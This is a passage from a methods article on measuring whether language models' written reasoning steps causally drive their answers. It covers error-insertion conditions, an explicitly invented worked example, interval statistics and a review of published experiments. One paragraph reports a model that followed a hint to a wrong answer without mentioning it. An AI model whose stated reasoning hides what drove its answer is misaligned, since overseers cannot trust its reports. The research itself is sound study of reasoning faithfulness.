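| Frozen attention | 54, because the model's usual attention takes nothing it needs from the step | 55, because the model uses the step as usual and can't turn away from it | 54 or 55, because both routes still run | Redundant can match either |

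A decorative step is the easiest explanation to rule out, because it predicts that no edit to the step will change the answer. Silent correction and redundant routes are much harder to separate, because an edit that makes the model more likely to catch the error may also make it less likely to use the written number over the result of a second route.

The result of changing the question is easy to misread. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) uses this kind of intervention to measure a direct effect, which is how much the answer changes when the question changes and the reasoning stays fixed. It interprets a large direct effect as a sign that the model gives more weight to the question than to the reasoning. That interpretation is reasonable for the run with the mismatch, but an answer of 66 doesn't show that the model ignored the chain. The model may have compared the chain with the question,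 found the wrong number of pens per box, and corrected it. An answer of 54 is more informative because it rules out a decorative step in that run.

Experimenters should write such predictions down before they collect data. Garcia did this for the experiment that crossed right and wrong reasoning with right and wrong answer lines, listing how the four accuracies should rank if the model's answer depended mainly on the reasoning, mainly on the answer line, or on both.

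### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An experimenter tests one model on 100 problems with small numbers and 100 with large ones, and samples 20 continuations of each problem in each condition. "Follows" means the model uses the written number even though that number is wrong or doesn't fit the question. "Silent" means the model answers correctly without commenting on the error. The remaining answers are wrong in some other way.

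| Condition | Small: follows | Small: explicit correction | Small: silent | Large: follows | Large: explicit correction | Large: silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle error | 10% | 20% | 69% | 45% | 22% | 30% |
| Obvious error | 2% | 43% | 54% | 8% | 55% | 34% |
| Consistent error | 36% | 6% | 57% | 71% | 9% | 17% |
| Changed question | 14% | 22% | 63% | 38% | 30% | 29% |
| Resampled error | too rare | too rare | too rare | 80% | 8% | 9% |
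| Next number only, attention free | 12% | – | 86% | 95% | – | 3% |
| Next number only, attention frozen | 58% | – | 40% | 96% | – | 2% |

The model correctly answers 97% of the small problems and 1% of the large ones from the question alone. It correctly answers 99% of the small problems and 96% of the large ones with an intact reasoning chain.

An ordinary inserted-error test would show that 52% of answers survived the subtle error. The model explicitly corrected the error in 22% of continuations, which leaves 30% unexplained.

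The model almost never gets these answers from the question alone, so it had not already worked them out separately from the written reasoning. When it had to write the next number immediately, it used the wrong product 95% of the time. The silent recoveries must therefore depend on something the model does when it has room to write.

Nearly all of the silent recoveries in this example repeat the multiplication correctly. The model might do this out of habit, whatever the first line contains, which would make that line decorative. The intact chain tests this. Suppose the model repeats the multiplication in 3% of continuations after a correct line, and in 29% after the subtle error (counting only silent recoveries). Then the error must have prompted the recalculation in at least 26% of continuations. Silent correction therefore explains at least 26 of the 30 points, and the other 4 remain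 undecided.

When the question was changed to have 39 pens per box, the model followed the line "147 × 38 = 5,586" just 38% of the time. The line's arithmetic is correct, so a model that checked only the arithmetic would still have followed it. The model must therefore often have compared the line with the question.

The resampled errors show how far the result applies to the model's own mistakes. Suppose the model wrote a wrong product on 40 of the 100 large problems, and on those 40 it followed its own errors 80% of the time and hand-made errors of the same size 52% of the time. The ordinary test, which uses hand-made errors, would then exaggerate how well the model corrects itself. These conditions can't show whether the model finds its own errors harder to notice or distrusts the hand-made ones because they don't look like its own writing.

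The small numbers are harder to interpret. The model can answer 97% of these problems from the question alone, so that control doesn't rule anything out. But the model followed the error less often when it was obvious and more often when it appeared twice, so the step can't be decorative in every case. The consistent error led to the wrong answer 36% of the time, so the step was decorative in at most 64% of cases. Freezing attention lowers this limit to 42%, but only if the intervention shows what the model normally does rather than forcing the model to rely on the text.

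The experiment can't show much more with the small numbers. After the subtle error, the model usually just writes "84 − 30 = 54". This doesn't show whether it calculated the 84 before or after it processed the 85, so silent correction and redundant routes both remain possible. Telling them apart would require evidence from unedited runs that the model was already doing a second calculation.

The model evidently depended on the written product for the large numbers, where it corrected many of the errors, but its dependence is unknown for the small ones. Pooling the two sets would hide this, because the model followed 27.5% of subtle errors overall, which might suggest that it mostly ignores its reasoning.

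### Statistics and reporting

Every condition should use the same questions, so that the experimenter can subtract one condition's result from another's on each question. This removes the variation caused by some questions being harder than others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends these paired differences for comparing models, and the same reasoning applies to comparing edits.

Sampling several continuations shows how often a model takes each path. Yee and colleagues and Garcia instead had the model always choose its most probable next token, which gives only one continuation per edit. That continuation either corrects the error or doesn't, so it can't reveal that the model would correct the error in, say, 45% of samples.

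However, 20 continuations of one question are not independent pieces of evidence. With 100 questions and a rate of 45%, treating all 2,000 continuations as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±2 percentage points. If the continuations of each question always agreed, the correct interval would be almost ±10 points. Real data fall in between. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, cites evidence that accounting for repeated samples can more than triple the standard error.

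A simple solution is to average the continuations for each question first. If s is the standard deviation of the differences between two conditions across n questions, then

95% interval ≈ average difference ± 1.96 × s / √n

In the worked example, silent recalculation was 26 points more common after the subtle error than after the intact chain. With s = 30 points and n = 100, the interval is 26 ± 5.9 points, or about 20 to 32. Sampling more continuations would reduce only the part of s due to chance within each question, so adding questions usually narrows the interval more.

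Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, give a good example of paired reporting. They had Qwen3-4B look up chains of two to six facts about invented entities, then changed a written step either by editing the text or by patching in the internal values from a run with a different entity. They counted a success only if the model gave the answer that the new entity implied. Text edits succeeded 88.2% of the time and patches 76.9%. On matched steps, only the text edit worked in 111 cases and only the patch in 14, so the gap wasn't due to different questions. But they calculated their intervals as if the 851 patches were independent, when they came from only 224 runs, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

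They conclude that text edits overstate how much the written steps matter, but patches may instead understate it. Even when they patched the original fact in the prompt, which should change everything that depends on it, the answer switched only 83% of the time. In contrast, the model in Kang and colleagues' GPT-OSS-20B experiment followed text edits less often than many of the internal changes. Researchers should therefore report both text-edit and internal results rather than assume the internal ones are correct.

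Some predictions in the table are that two rates will be equal. A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't establish this, since the experiment may be too small to detect a real difference. The experimenter should decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, say 5 points, and claim equality only if the whole interval for the difference falls within that limit in either direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses limits of this kind, along with a null test that compares two samples from the same model. Here, the null test would compare two batches of continuations from the intact chain, and an apparent difference between them would mean something is wrong with the analysis.

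Explicit corrections need their own column, as in the worked example, because they show that the model registered the error. The experimenter should publish the labelling criteria and have people label a random sample. If an automatic judge does the rest, its mistakes can be estimated from that sample. Suppose the judge recognizes 90% of real explicit corrections but also applies the label to 10% of other continuations. If it labels 30% of all continuations as explicit corrections, the true share is

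(0.30 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 25%

Finally, researchers should estimate a range for the share of cases each explanation could account for, instead of giving the model one label. Fu and colleagues write that a model's real behaviour is most likely a mixture of reasoning and explaining, but they still assign one causal structure to each model and task. Randomizing GPT-4's reasoning lowered its accuracy from 70.8% to 62.6% on one set of logic problems and from 68.6% to 63.7% on another. Only the first drop was statistically significant, so they classified the first task as a causal chain and the second as isolation, although the effects were not very different.

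### How close published experiments come

No published experiment appears to combine more than about half of the eight conditions. These are some of the closest.

| Experiment | Conditions included | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Yee and colleagues | Intact chain, subtle error, obvious error, consistent error | Question only, changed question, resampled error, internal measurement |
| Kang and colleagues | Intact chain, single error, frozen attention | Question only, consistent error with free continuation, changed question, resampled error |
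| Jia and Mu | Intact chain, errors of three sizes, other internal measurements | Question only, consistent error, changed question, resampled error, frozen attention |
| Garcia | Question only, intact chain, errors in each part of the chain | Consistent error, changed question, resampled error, internal measurement |
| Macar and colleagues | Intact chain, hand edits, resampled sentences, changed prompt with the old chain | Question only, subtle and obvious errors, internal measurement |

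Yee and colleagues ran the closest behavioural test, but they tested consistent errors only on GPT-4. Kang and colleagues made the most relevant internal measurement, but only for additions in a fixed format. Jia and Mu say the natural next experiment is to test errors that stay consistent over several steps.

Macar and colleagues used hints in a version of the changed-question test. They took chains in which a DeepSeek-distilled model had followed a hint to a wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They removed the hint from the prompt, kept part of the chain and sampled 100 continuations. The more of the chain they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint therefore still influenced the answer through the retained text. They did not combine this test with inserted arithmetic errors.

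*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* compares errors placed in a model's own reasoning with errors placed in reasoning from elsewhere. This comparison helps to measure the effect of unfamiliar text, but the experimenters inserted the errors in both cases, so it doesn't replace a test with errors that the model made itself.

Adding up results from these experiments can't replace a combined one, because they used different models, problems and ways of obtaining the answer. For a combined experiment, access to models is more of an obstacle than the number of samples. Freezing attention requires a model whose internal values researchers can change, which excludes the leading commercial systems unless their developers run the test. Eight conditions, with 200 questions per condition and 20 continuations per question, would need 32,000 outputs, which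 is close to the 28,584 continuations Jia and Mu analysed from Gemma alone.
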